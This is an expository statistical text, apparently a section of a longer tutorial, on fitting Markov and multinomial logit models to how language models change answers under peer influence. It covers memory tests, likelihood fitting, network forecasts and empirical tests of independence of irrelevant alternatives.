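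The most direct way to check whether one step of memory is enough is to split a row of the transition matrix by the previous answer. If one step is enough, a language model at B should stay there equally often whether it came from A or was already at B. Another check is to compare changes over two steps with the one-step matrix's predictions. In the running example without peers, a language model that starts at B should be at A two answers later with probability 0.46 and at B with probability 0.29. If 40% of such sequences are at B instead, something other than the current answer is affecting the next one.

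*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies the two-step check to hidden regimes in reasoning models rather than to answers. It compares the mismatch with that in shuffled sequences. This is weak evidence for one step of memory, because doing better than shuffled sequences shows that order matters but not that one step captures all of the dependence on earlier states.

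A formal alternative fits a second chain in which the next answer depends on the last two, and asks whether the improvement justifies the extra parameters. For the records of AI agents at work, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC difference = −2 × (gain in log-likelihood) + 2 × (number of extra parameters)

A positive difference favours the simpler chain. With four states, the one-step chain has 12 free probabilities and the two-step chain has 48, so the log-likelihood must rise by more than 36 to justify using the two-step chain. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* uses, is stricter. With 5,200 transitions, the required rise is about 154, so BIC can favour the one-step chain even when there is a fair amount of memory.

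A model with one step of memory forecasts averages nearly as well as a model with two, but it misses some of the effect of earlier turns in individual conversations. When Simhi and colleagues predicted the share of conversations in agreement at each turn, the mean error was 7.1 percentage points with one step and 6.3 with two, compared with 12.2 for a constant prediction. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) compares conversations in which some behaviour appeared in every recent turn with conversations in which one earlier turn lacked it. The last turn had by far the largest effect on whether the behaviour appeared again, but the turns two and three back also had some effect.

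Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, had groups of three language models discuss a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. They regressed each new choice on the agent's previous choice, the average choice of its peers, and the choice it had made before the discussion. The initial choice still had an effect after the regression accounted for the other two. This suggests repairing the model by adding a bonus for the initial answer to the utility, which takes one parameter, whereas a full two-step chain takes 36. A bonus that grows with the number of rounds an agent has kept an answer would serve a similar purpose.

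The researcher can also remove memory by showing the language model only its latest answer, as in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. The paper uses a single round of self-correction to estimate how often right answers stay right and how often wrong answers become right, then predicts accuracy over five rounds from these two rates. The predictions matched the observed curves well. Even with this design, pooling easy and hard questions can make the data appear to have memory, which is one reason to use mixed logit.

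### The likelihood

The fit looks for the coefficients that make the recorded answers most probable. Each record contributes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer that actually came next:

log-likelihood = sum over records of [V(next answer) − ln(sum of exp V(k) over all available answers k)]

A move from B to A without peers adds ln 0.30, or −1.20, to the log-likelihood. The same move when all peers answer A adds ln 0.76, or −0.27, because the model gives it a higher probability. Only a_D is set to zero, so D still receives the bonus for being the current answer and the effect of any peers who answer "don't know". That leaves five coefficients to estimate: a_A, a_B, a_C, s and b.

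Because the utility here is a weighted sum of recorded features, the log-likelihood has no local maximum below the global one, and standard software finds the maximum reliably. But the data must vary enough to separate the coefficients. If every prompt shows peers who all answer A, then b and a_A appear only as a sum, and they can't be estimated separately, however many such records there are.

At the maximum of the likelihood, the fitted model's expected totals automatically equal the observed totals for the number of unchanged answers and the number of times each answer comes next. Agreement on those totals is therefore no evidence that the model is right. A more useful check compares expected and observed values for quantities that fitting does not force to match, such as how often the language model stays at each answer separately, or how often it switches when its peers are evenly split.

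### Penalties and standard errors

Maximum likelihood fails when an outcome never occurs under some condition. Suppose the utility has a separate coefficient for moves from "don't know" to C, and the log contains no such move. The likelihood keeps rising as that coefficient falls, so the coefficient has no finite estimate. Subtracting a penalty from the log-likelihood, such as a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients, keeps the estimate finite.

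Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, use a different penalty, developed by the statistician David Firth, that suits rare outcomes. In their game, 36 language models must all agree on red or blue, but half earn more if red wins and half if blue wins. The open models reached agreement in only 165 of 2,160 games. The penalized regression predicts whether a group will agree, not how individual models will answer, but the difficulty with rare outcomes is the same.

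Jain and colleagues recommend a penalty when many features describe the prompt's text. The strength of the penalty should be based on performance on held-out questions. Holding out individual records doesn't work as well, because other records of the same question would remain in the training data. A penalty on squared coefficients also makes the choice of baseline answer matter, because it pulls the other answers' utilities towards the baseline's, which is set to zero.

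Standard errors should account for the similarity among answers to the same question. Five copies of GPT-4o answering a badly worded question don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. The usual remedy is to draw whole questions at random with replacement, keep all the records of each one, refit the model, and repeat many times. Hao and colleagues found that 29.3% of stable answers switched to a peer's, and resampling by question gave a 95% interval of 27.5% to 31.2%. Treating the 3,277 answers as independent would give about 27.7% to 30.9%. The difference is modest here, but it grows with the number of records per question. In a network, where each answer can influence later ones, whole runs should be resampled as well.

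### From one language model to a network

Jain and colleagues use fitted transition probabilities to forecast how a network of language models will behave. The utility of each state depends on the language model's current state, how many neighbours can influence it, what those neighbours answered, the text of its prompt, and a setting the operator controls, such as the number of tokens the model may use for reasoning. The same coefficients apply to every transition.

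Following every agent in a large network is impractical, so they track the share of agents in each state. For agents with a given number of neighbours, the equation has this form:

rate of change of the share in state j = (sum over other states i of share in i × rate from i to j) − (share in j × sum of rates from j to other states)

The rate from i to j is the average of the logit transition probability over the possible mixes of neighbours' answers, weighted by how likely each mix is. This mean-field approximation replaces an agent's actual neighbours with random draws from the network. Agents with many outgoing links are drawn more often because more agents see their answers.

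In the running example, such feedback can turn a clear majority into a near-consensus. Suppose a very large network consists of agents with the utilities above, and each agent sees the shares of the whole population. If the shares start at their no-peer values, with 0.64 at A, the share at A rises to about 0.96, because each agent that moves to A makes A slightly more attractive to the others.

Jain and colleagues prove a theorem about where such a network settles when it has only two states, truthful and hallucinating. They assume that more truthful neighbours never make the truth less attractive. Then there is always at least one equilibrium, a share of truthful agents that reproduces itself. If the operator increases a control that favours the truth, the equilibrium share doesn't fall. Their condition for a single equilibrium that the network reaches from any starting point is

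S / (4η) < 1

S is the steepest rise in the log-odds of truth as the share of truthful neighbours goes from 0 to 1. η is the smallest possible sum of the two switching probabilities, from hallucinating to truthful and back. The 4 appears because a logit probability rises by at most a quarter of the rise in its log-odds. In plain terms, agents must not respond too strongly to their neighbours relative to how readily they switch anyway.

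This condition is hard to meet when answers are sticky. In a two-state version of the running example with only A and B, one more truthful neighbour is also one fewer hallucinating neighbour, so S is 2 + 2 = 4. When agents see many neighbours, η is about 1/3, and the ratio is then 3, well above the limit. Direct calculation shows that this network still has only one equilibrium, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. GPT-4o also seems to fail it. In Hao and colleagues' experiment with constructed peers, the log-odds of a right answer rose by 4.9 nats as the share of correct peers went from 0 to 3/4, which makes S at least 6.6. With no correct peers, only 5.6% of wrong answers became right, so η can't exceed 1.06, and the ratio is at least 1.5.

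Where the guarantee fails, a network may have two stable outcomes, one mostly truthful and one mostly hallucinating, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. Some of Jain and colleagues' larger experiments may show this. They connected 100 copies of Llama-3.1-8B and gave about a third of them a text with the correct information. When the agents exchanged only answers about news events, the final share of truthful agents averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.41. A spread that large means many networks ended close to all truthful or all hallucinating. When the agents could add 50 tokens of text, the average was similar (0.62) but the standard deviation fell to 0.04. The extreme outcomes in the answer-only runs could also come from differences between questions, and Jain and colleagues didn't fit the logit model to any of these runs.

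### How good were the forecasts?

Jain and colleagues tested the logit model on a separate network of 100 agents, all running Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. They wrote five factual questions, such as who invented printing with movable type, each with three specific answers and "I don't know". They gave 20% of the agents a text that supported the right answer, 30% a misleading text, and 50% an irrelevant one. At each step, they picked a link at random and showed one agent's answer to the other, which then answered again.

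They fitted the transition probabilities to the first 150 interactions and used the mean-field equation to predict how the population would evolve. They did this once with logit probabilities and once with plain empirical estimates. Over ten runs, the results were:

| Transition probabilities | Correlation with observed path | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.899 ± 0.037 | 0.039 ± 0.026 |
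| Plain empirical estimates | 0.932 ± 0.014 | 0.044 ± 0.055 |

The correlation measures whether the predicted and observed paths rise and fall together, and would still be perfect if the forecast were too low by a constant amount. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the predicted shares are from the observed ones, and is zero for a perfect forecast. The logit version is slightly worse on correlation and slightly better on KL divergence. The KL difference is far smaller than the variation between runs, so the two versions appear to perform about equally well.

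That result is useful because it means that forcing the transitions into a logit form reduced accuracy only slightly. But the setting could reveal few of the logit model's advantages. Each agent saw one neighbour's answer at a time and there were three states, so a full table needs only nine rows, and 150 interactions are enough to estimate most of them fairly well. Jain and colleagues also fitted and tested the model under the same conditions, so the comparison doesn't show whether the utilities can predict answer changes under a new prompt or with a new mix of neighbours, which was a main reason for using them.

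The comparison also doesn't test IIA, since every agent had the same four options at every step. The theorem can't show whether IIA holds either, because with only two states there is no third answer to affect the choice between them. If adding a second wrong answer drew agents mainly from the first wrong answer and hardly any from the truth, IIA would be false, but the forecasts for this network could still be just as good.

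## What IIA implies for switching between answers

Once a researcher has fitted multinomial logit to transitions from one option list, the fitted utilities also give probabilities for lists that nobody has tried. Those probabilities follow from IIA, the rule that other options don't affect the odds between two answers. The proof takes two lines, with V for utility and w for weight as before, and S for the sum of the weights over the option list:

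P(j) / P(k) = (w_j / S) / (w_k / S) = w_j / w_k

log-odds of j against k = V_j − V_k

The other answers enter only through S, which cancels.

*Survey Statistics* (2026), a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science, notes that IIA also implies Luce's ratio rule. Suppose IIA holds and every answer has a nonzero probability. Let each answer's weight be its probability divided by the probability of "don't know" on the full list. Under IIA, the ratio between any two answers' probabilities is the same on every shorter list, so the probabilities stay proportional to the weights. Because the probabilities must sum to 1, each one equals the answer's weight divided by the sum of the weights on that list. If IIA fails, no logit model whose utilities ignore the option list can be right, whatever features the utilities include.

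### Removing an answer

In the running example, a language model that currently answers B has weights of 3 for A, 5 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D ("don't know"). If the prompt no longer lists C, the sum of the weights falls from 10 to 9, and the row from B becomes 0.333 for A, 0.556 for B and 0.111 for D. C's probability of 0.10 goes to the remaining answers in proportion to their previous probabilities, so B gets more than half of it.

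IIA would be false for a language model that keeps B half the time whatever the alternatives are, and compares the other answers only when it gives B up. Removing C would then leave B at 0.50 and raise A to 0.375 and D to 0.125, so the odds of A against B would rise from 0.60 to 0.75. This "stay or go" pattern seems natural for changes of answer.

Of the switches away from B, 60% go to A, 20% to C and 20% to D. IIA also implies that if the prompt removes B from the list, the language model should choose A, C and D with these same probabilities. The prompt has to say that B is unavailable, not that it is wrong, because telling the language model that B is wrong may change the utilities of the other answers.

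Surveys have long removed "don't know" in this way. In the blog's example, a survey first offers Left, Right and Other, where Other can include "don't know", and then pushes respondents to choose between Left and Right. Under IIA, the ratio of Left to Right is the same both times. A prompt that forbids "don't know" is the equivalent for a language model. From D, the weights of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 1, so a language model that has just answered "don't know" should choose them with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 when pushed. If it tends to answer "don't know" when it leans towards A but can't verify it, the probability of A will be higher than 0.60.

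Luce's condition is easy to confuse with another one called independence of irrelevant alternatives, due to the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's condition applies to choices without randomness and requires, roughly, that someone who picks B from a list still picks B when other options are removed. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) works out the connection between the two. A language model can pass a test of Arrow's condition and fail Luce's. If removing C changed the row to 0.20 for A, 0.70 for B and 0.10 for D, B would still be the most likely answer, but its odds against A would have risen from 1.67 to 3.5. An experiment that records only the most common answer would not detect this change.

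### Making one answer more attractive

A similar rule applies when the option list stays the same and one answer gains support. When the language model sees peers who all answer A, the probability of A rises from 0.30 to 0.76. The other three answers each lose the same fraction of their probability, so B remains five times as likely as C.

Five sevenths of A's gain comes from B whether A became more attractive because of a peer, a hint or a clearer wording. Steenburgh (2008), in *The Invariant Proportion of Substitution Property (IPS) of Discrete-Choice Models*, uses laptops to explain why this is implausible. Suppose a mid-range laptop competes with a light, slow one and a heavy, fast one. Making it lighter should win customers mainly from the light laptop, and making it faster should win them mainly from the fast one. In multinomial logit the split is the same for both improvements. Nested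 logit can let close substitutes lose more than distant ones, but Steenburgh proves that the split still doesn't depend on which feature improved. For a language model, the same share of A's gain would have to come from B whether a hint rules out B or only praises A, unless the modeller gives the two hints separate effects on B.

The rule of proportional losses applies only to answers whose own utilities stay the same. Suppose the peers had all answered B before they moved to A. B then loses their support, and its odds against C drop from about 37 to 5. This doesn't violate IIA, because B's own utility has changed. The utilities of C and D haven't changed, so the two should remain equally likely throughout, and a modeller should check pairs like these.

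When peers change their answers, the list of options stays the same. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences uses IIA broadly, to cover both which other options are present and what their properties are. *The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) separates the two. There, IIA concerns which options are available, while "context independence" means that changing a third option's utility doesn't affect the odds between the first two. Logit needs both. Breitmoser interprets the experiments on people as showing that context independence typically fails and IIA does not, a much more favorable view of IIA than in most of the literature. So if peers choosing A reduce the probabilities of B and C by different proportions, the logit model is wrong, but this doesn't show what would happen if C were removed from the list.

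### Adding a clone

A clone is an added option that means the same as an existing one. Suppose B is "60%" and the prompt now also lists "three fifths". If the clone has the same weight as B, the weights in the row from B sum to 15. The probability of A falls from 0.30 to 0.20, and the combined probability of the two wordings of B rises from 0.50 to 0.67, even though the language model has no new evidence and no new answer to consider.

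| Row from B | A | B | Clone of B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clone | 0.30 | 0.50 | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Clone with B's weight | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Clone with weight 1 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Choice by meaning | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The last row shows what would happen if the language model first chose a meaning and then picked one of its wordings at random. That seems the most sensible behaviour, but it violates IIA because the odds of A against the original wording of B double from 0.6 to 1.2.

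The error grows over repeated rounds. Without the clone or peers, the right answer A has a long-run share of 0.64. With a clone that shares B's staying bonus, the forecast falls to 0.52 with the same utilities. More clones increase the error. With ten equal wordings of B on the list, the predicted chance of moving from B to A is only 0.05.

The third row of the table depends on how the modeller codes the bonus for the current answer. If the modeller codes it by meaning, "three fifths" gets the bonus whenever the current answer is "60%", and the predicted probability of A falls by 10 percentage points. If the modeller codes it by exact wording, the clone gets no bonus and its weight is 1. Multinomial logit then treats the clone like an unrelated new wrong answer, and the probability of A falls by only 3 points, to 0.27. The modeller faces the same choice with the effect of peers, since a peer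 who answers "60%" may or may not count as support for "three fifths".

Merging the two wordings into one state leaves open what weight that state should have. If the merged state keeps a weight of 5, the clone has no effect, and if its weight is 10, the clone has the full effect that IIA implies. The clone therefore raises the log-odds of B's meaning against A by between zero and ln 2 (0.69 nats), unless the language model reacts to the duplication in some more unusual way. Only an experiment with and without the clone can show the size of the increase.

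### Debreu's objection

Debreu, in his review of Luce's book, illustrated the problem of near-copies with a choice between records, which *The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) retells. A listener can choose a recording of Debussy's quartet or one of Beethoven's eighth symphony, and slightly prefers the Debussy. If the Debussy has a weight of 3 and the Beethoven a weight of 2, the listener chooses the Debussy with probability 3/5. Suppose the listener is then also offered an equally good recording of the same symphony under another conductor. Under Luce's axiom, the probability of choosing the Debussy falls to 3/7, so adding the second recording makes the listener choose Beethoven more often than Debussy.

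Most textbooks use a version with buses. A commuter is equally likely to take the train or a red bus, and the operator then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. Luce's rule gives each option 1/3, whereas common sense suggests the train should stay at about 1/2. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) proposes a small change to Luce's model that allows the train's share to take any value from 0.33 to 0.5. It credits Debreu with the bus example too, but Steenburgh traces it to McFadden in 1974. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) points out that under logit, the train's probability falls towards zero as more and more identical buses are added.

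Replacing the Gumbel noise with independent normal noise does not fix the problem with similar options. McFadden uses the example of a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour. In every pair, each option is chosen half the time. With all three on offer, the pony should keep 1/2 and each bicycle should get 1/4. But if a model gives the three options equal utilities and independent noise from the same distribution, each has a probability of 1/3 by symmetry, whatever that distribution is. Independent normal noise does break IIA in the strict sense, because the odds between two options then shift a little with the list, but the probabilities here are still 1/3. McFadden concludes that a useful extension has to take account of how similar the options are. The two bicycles must have related noise, or the utility of each must depend on whether the other is on offer.

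*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) applies the objection to text. Suppose people are equally likely to prefer dogs or cats, and a language model has to guess someone's favourite pet. With "dog" and "cat" on the list, logit gives each a probability of 1/2. If the list also includes "feline", "dog" falls to 1/3. Xu and colleagues avoid this by assuming two types of people. Dog lovers always choose "dog", while cat lovers pick at random between "cat" and "feline", so "dog" stays at 1/2. Mixed logit also averages over different types of people.

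Xu and colleagues are mainly concerned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a language model on people's choices between responses. Here clones distort the fitted utilities as well as the forecasts. For the question of whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel prize, they consider lists with one short GPT-3.5 response and three more informative GPT-4 responses. The fitted logit model can score the GPT-3.5 kind higher even if a large majority of annotators prefer the GPT-4 kind. In a hypothetical example, if 70% of annotators prefer the informative kind and spread their choices evenly, each GPT-4 response gets about 23% of the choices and the GPT-3.5 response gets 30%, so the model assigns the GPT-3.5 response a higher utility.

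If the recorded transitions come from prompts that list the right answer in three wordings and the wrong answer in one, a multinomial logit model will underestimate how attractive the right answer is. It will then predict too few switches from the wrong answer to the right one for prompts that list each answer once.

The examples of near-copies suggest that Luce's axiom, which he defended as a "canon of probabilistic rationality", is a poor standard for judging language models. Most people would want a language model to ignore a redundant wording, but a model that does so violates the axiom. Whether language models do ignore redundant wordings has to be tested. Synonyms such as "cat" and "feline" appear in very different places in training text, so a model may not treat them as equivalent.

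### When IIA restricts nothing

IIA restricts nothing when there are only two states, since any probability strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as a logit. Jain and colleagues' theorem about where a network settles covers only this case, so evidence against IIA would not undermine it. Such evidence could undermine an extension to three states, because agents who switch to "don't know" could come mainly from one of the other two states.

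With more states, IIA still places no restriction on the transition matrix if the option list never changes and every cell has its own parameter. With the running example's four states, twelve free utilities can exactly reproduce any transition matrix that has no zeros, so the logit only re-expresses the table. The same is true when each peer condition has its own table. In Jain and colleagues' test, which used three states and one neighbour's answer at a time, a full set of 18 utilities would have matched the empirical estimates exactly and so could not have tested IIA.

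The running example uses far fewer than twelve parameters. Without peers, it has three baseline utilities and one bonus for the current answer. These four parameters restrict the matrix, but most of the restrictions do not come from IIA. For instance, they imply that A is three times as likely as C whether the current answer is B or D. If the data show that the odds of A over C are 3 from B but 1 from D, the utility function is too simple, and the modeller can add an effect for one of the moves from D and keep multinomial logit.

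IIA applies within a row, meaning that the odds between two next answers from the same current answer must stay the same as other options come and go. The odds can differ between rows. In the running example, the odds of A against B are 15 from A, 0.6 from B and 3 from C. This is consistent with IIA because the current answer is one of the conditions under which the language model chooses, like the prompt or the peers' answers, and utilities may depend on conditions in any way. McFadden's 1976 logit formula for transition probabilities assumes that everyone in the population follows the same probabilities. If these probabilities differ between questions, IIA may hold in the row for each question but fail in the row for all questions pooled.

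### Utilities that depend on rival answers

The two-line proof assumes that an answer's utility doesn't depend on the other answers in the list. Universal logit, which McFadden introduced in 1975, drops that assumption but keeps the independent Gumbel noise. Each answer's utility may then include attributes of the other answers, and the probabilities are still a softmax of the utilities.

The model can handle clones with one extra term, which subtracts from each answer's utility the logarithm of the number of listed answers that share its meaning. When the prompt lists "60%" and "three fifths", the utility of each wording of B falls by ln 2, so each has a weight of 2.5 instead of 5. The weights again sum to 10, so A's probability stays at 0.30 and each wording of B gets 0.25. IIA fails here even though the noise for every option is still an independent Gumbel draw. Betancourt notes more generally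 that utilities can depend on how many alternatives are available.

Proportional losses can fail in the same way. Suppose peers who answer A also explain why B is wrong. The modeller can let the share of peers at A raise A's utility by up to 2 and lower B's by up to 1. If all peers answer A, the weights in the row from B are 22.2, 1.8, 1 and 1, which give probabilities of 0.85 for A, 0.07 for B and 0.04 each for C and D. B goes from five times as likely as C to less than twice as likely. Context independence therefore fails, but IIA in Breitmoser's narrower sense still holds, because removing C from the list would not affect the odds of A against B.

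The difference between universal logit and its competitors is partly notational. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows that nested logit, and the wider family of models McFadden built around it, can also be written as softmax with an extra term that depends on the other options. In nested logit, each option's own utility stays fixed and the extra term comes from noise shared between options, while universal logit lets the modeller choose the term freely.

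Steenburgh warns that a universal logit may not agree with any random utility model. If listing C lowered B's utility by 1, for example, adding C to a list of A, B and D would raise A's probability from 0.33 to 0.44. In a random utility model with fixed utilities, adding an option can't raise the probability of an existing one. This effect isn't necessarily a defect when modelling a language model, since C may expose a flaw in B, but the modeller should have evidence for it before including it.

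Richer models also need more data. A term that depends on the option list can't be estimated from a log in which the list never varies, and even when the list does vary, a richer model can overfit. Farias, Jagabathula and Shah (2009), in *A Non-parametric Approach to Modeling Choice with Limited Data*, predicted a car maker's sales from the range of small SUVs on dealers' lots. Mixed logit did worse relative to multinomial logit as the amount of training data shrank. With a few hundred transitions, a model that wrongly assumes IIA may well forecast better than a more realistic one.

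## Testing IIA by changing the option list

The most direct way to test IIA is to add or remove one option, without changing the rest of the prompt, and check whether the odds between two other options change. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives the example of a survey question about how important family is. With "not at all important" on the list, a language model might give 84% to "very important" and 7% to "not very important". With that option removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%, even though the model had hardly ever chosen it. The log-odds between the two remaining answers fall by about 0.9 nats, whereas IIA requires them to stay the same.

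A shift like this has other possible causes. Changing the list can also change the position or letter of the remaining options, and many systems give slightly different probabilities when run twice on the same prompt. A good test has to separate these two effects from the effect of changing which options are listed.

### Which option to add

Suppose B in the running example is "60%". A researcher could add a dissimilar option ("Tuesday"), a similar one ("62%") or a clone ("three fifths"). Each can reveal a different kind of IIA failure.

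A far option attracts almost no answers, so if adding it changes the odds between A and B, competition for answers can't be the cause. Adding an option similar to B tests whether similar answers take probability mainly from each other. The extreme case is a clone, which is B reworded. The pairwise shift is the change in the log-odds of A against the original wording of B, and the pooled shift is the change in the log-odds of A against both wordings together. If the clone is as attractive as B, IIA predicts a pairwise shift of 0 and a pooled shift of −0.69. If the model instead chooses by meaning and splits B's probability equally between the two wordings, the shifts are +0.69 and 0.

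### Separating the list from order and noise

Order effects can be larger than the effect under test. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) tested jev-1.13.0, the commercial decision model, on the four-option questions of GPQA-Diamond. Of the answers that were right at first, 16.4% became wrong when the options were reordered, compared with 4.1% when the question was repeated unchanged. Twelve reproductions of Jev always repeated their original choices when the question was unchanged, but each lost between 24% and 67% of its right answers when the options were reordered.

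*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) found that reordering the options mainly changes answers when the two leading options have similar probabilities. IIA tests usually use these cases, where log-odds are easiest to measure. Order effects also grow with the length of the list. In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), even with a method designed to reduce these effects, reordering changed under 1% of answers with two options but more than 10% with twenty.

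The usual remedy is to present each list in several balanced orders. Suppose being listed first adds 0.4 to an option's log-odds against another, and the log-odds of A against B would otherwise be 0.6. They are then 1.0 with A first and 0.2 with B first, which average to 0.6. Three options have only six orders, so a researcher can run them all. With five options there are 120, so a researcher would draw a random sample and use the same relative order of the original options in both lists.

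Option letters also need balancing. *Prism-1* (Teng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) varied letters and positions separately for two open models, Gemma 4 (12B) and Qwen3-8B. Changing only the letters altered 9.1% of Gemma's answers and 14.0% of Qwen's. Moving the options while each kept its own letter altered 12.0% and 22.7%, respectively.

Repeats deal with noise. Simply averaging the absolute size of the shifts would exaggerate them, because noise makes an absolute value larger even when the true shift is zero. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju run every list twice and subtract the noise from the squared shift:

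squared excess = shift² − (r₂² + r₃²) / 2

Here r₂ is the difference between two identical runs of the two-option list, and r₃ is the same difference for the three-option list. If the shift is 0.30 and the repeats differ by 0.10 and 0.12, the squared excess is 0.078, and its square root is 0.28. The squared excess can be negative for a single question, so the researcher averages it over many questions before taking the root. The root of that average is the typical size of the shift with the noise removed.

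It is best to fix the decision rules in advance, because a researcher who tests several added options in several orders can nearly always find one combination that looks significant. The rules should also state what would count as support for IIA, since a shift that isn't significantly different from zero may only reflect a lack of data. Rajput and colleagues would accept IIA for the clone only if the 90% interval for the pairwise shift lay within ±0.10 and the 95% interval for the pooled shift included −0.69. They set mirror-image conditions for choice by meaning and planned to call any other result intermediate.

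### One extra option in a commercial decision model

Rajput and colleagues had jev-1.13.0 label short texts, such as customers' messages to a bank, making 299,463 calls for less than $7. For each text, they first offered only the right label and the strongest wrong one, then added a third. They measured how the log-odds between the first two labels shifted on 647 texts where both had a probability of at least 5%. Log-odds are unstable when one probability is near zero, especially here, because Jev reports probabilities in steps of 0.01.

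In the table below, a positive average shift favours the right label. The added label is listed last. The ranges cover the two main datasets, and the last column comes from the banking dataset.

| Added label | Typical size of shift (nats) | Average shift (nats) | Probability taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 | 0.1% |
| Random, from the same set | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 | 0.1% |
| Similar to the right label | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 | 1.0% |
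| Similar to the wrong label | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 | 1.3% |
| Paraphrase of the wrong label | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 | 10.4% |

Every kind of added label moved the odds by more than noise would, so IIA fails for Jev. The noise in a comparison with a far label was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. A shift of 0.3 nats would move a probability of 0.70 down to 0.63 or up to 0.76, which rarely changes the top label. Adding one label that wasn't a paraphrase changed the top label for 5–6% of the banking texts, compared with 1% for identical repeats.

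The typical shift is much larger than the average shift because shifts in opposite directions cancel out. For far labels, most of the IIA failure is specific to the text, so averaging a transition matrix over many questions would largely remove it, but it would still distort forecasts for individual questions.

The far label's effect is a problem for nested and mixed logit as well as multinomial logit. In any random utility model with fixed utilities, adding an option never raises the probability of another, so a new option that takes 0.1% can lower any other by at most 0.1 percentage points. For a label at 5%, that is a shift of 0.02 nats, about a tenth of the typical shift in the table. Nested and mixed logit have the same limit, so if these averages also hold for individual texts, neither model can explain why far labels matter.

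Similar labels behaved more as expected. Adding a label close to the wrong answer lowered that answer's probability and helped the right one. But adding a label close to the right answer did it no detectable harm, and there is no obvious explanation for this asymmetry. The size of the effects also depended on the added label's position. A label similar to the wrong answer shifted the odds by +0.18 when listed first and +0.10 when last.

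The result for the paraphrase fell between the two predictions, with a pairwise shift of +0.365 and a pooled shift of −0.110. The right label's probability fell only from 0.656 to 0.640, which is close to choice by meaning, while IIA predicts about 0.49. But the paraphrase received only about a third of the wrong answer's combined share instead of half. Rajput and colleagues divide the pairwise shift by ln 2 to get a substitution fraction, which is 0 under IIA, 1 under choice by meaning, and 0.53 here. A nested logit model can also represent partial substitution.

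The substitution fraction depends on how good the paraphrases were. A language model wrote them, and in a quarter of the texts the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording. Some paraphrases may have differed in meaning from the original, so true clones could behave differently. Rajput and colleagues suggest varying the similarity from exact duplicates to related concepts, which would help show whether they do.

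Making the request longer doesn't by itself change the odds. Adding up to 128 unrelated questions to the same call changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001. The change in odds seems to come from options that belong to the same question.

### Longer lists and changing temperatures

The shifts get larger as the list grows. Rajput and colleagues kept the right label and its rival in the first two positions and added up to 253 others. With unrelated labels, the typical shift rose from 0.26 nats at four options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. With labels mostly from the same set, it reached 0.80. Unrelated labels also shifted the odds against the right answer, by 0.31 nats on average at 255 options.

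Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, found growth in the opposite direction. They tested Laya, a small open model that reads a text, a question and the options in one pass. They used nested lists, starting with the right answer and one randomly chosen rival and adding the other options one at a time. This design follows the same pair throughout. If they had drawn a new random list at each length, some of the change would have come from having different rivals.

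Laya's reported probabilities could easily mislead a researcher testing IIA, because the software that runs the released version divides the raw scores by a temperature that depends on the number of options. The temperature is 1.91 for two options, 1.76 for three to five and 1.00 for six to ten. On a set of support-ticket topics, the gap in raw scores between the right answer and its rival grew from 5.3 with two options to 6.0 with ten. In the reported probabilities, the log-odds would rise from 2.8 (5.3 / 1.91) to 6.0, mostly because of the change in temperature.

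Khan and colleagues therefore multiplied the log-odds by the temperature before comparing lists. For someone who uses the reported probabilities, the whole rise is a failure of IIA. But a modeller who knows the temperatures can correct for them and keep multinomial logit, and needs a different model only for the rise that remains after the correction.

With the temperatures removed, the gap still grew with each doubling of the list, by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released version and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in a version that Khan and colleagues had fine-tuned. Every interval excluded zero. They had predicted that the gap would instead shrink in the released version.

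The fine-tuned version always uses a temperature of 5, so the largest of these figures, 2.07 nats in raw scores, is about 0.41 nats in the odds that a user sees. In those odds, the range for that version is 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling, much closer to the shifts in Jev. The fine-tuned version has larger raw scores, which probably accounts for much of the difference between the two versions.

Adding options helped the right answer in Laya, but adding unrelated ones hurt it in Jev, so a single correction for list length is unlikely to suit every system. Khan and colleagues' tests also used synthetic texts labeled by a language model.

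### Can pairs predict the full list?

IIA also implies that choices between two options determine the choice from a longer list. In the row from B, the odds of A are 0.6 against B and 3 against each of C and D. The probability of A on the full list is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + 1/0.6 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 0.30

Khan and colleagues gave Laya each pair of options separately and compared the results with those from the full lists. The pairs predicted accuracy well, since the share of lists on which the right answer won all its pairs was within 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points of the accuracy on the full lists. Their predictions of the right answer's probability were poor, with an average error of 9 to 23 points.

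The good match in accuracy also hides errors that cancel out. Results from pairs and full lists matched on whether the right answer won for only 78% to 94% of individual lists. In 22% to 38% of Laya's errors on full lists, the right answer had won all its pairs. A transition matrix consists of probabilities, so it requires more than accurate predictions of the winner.

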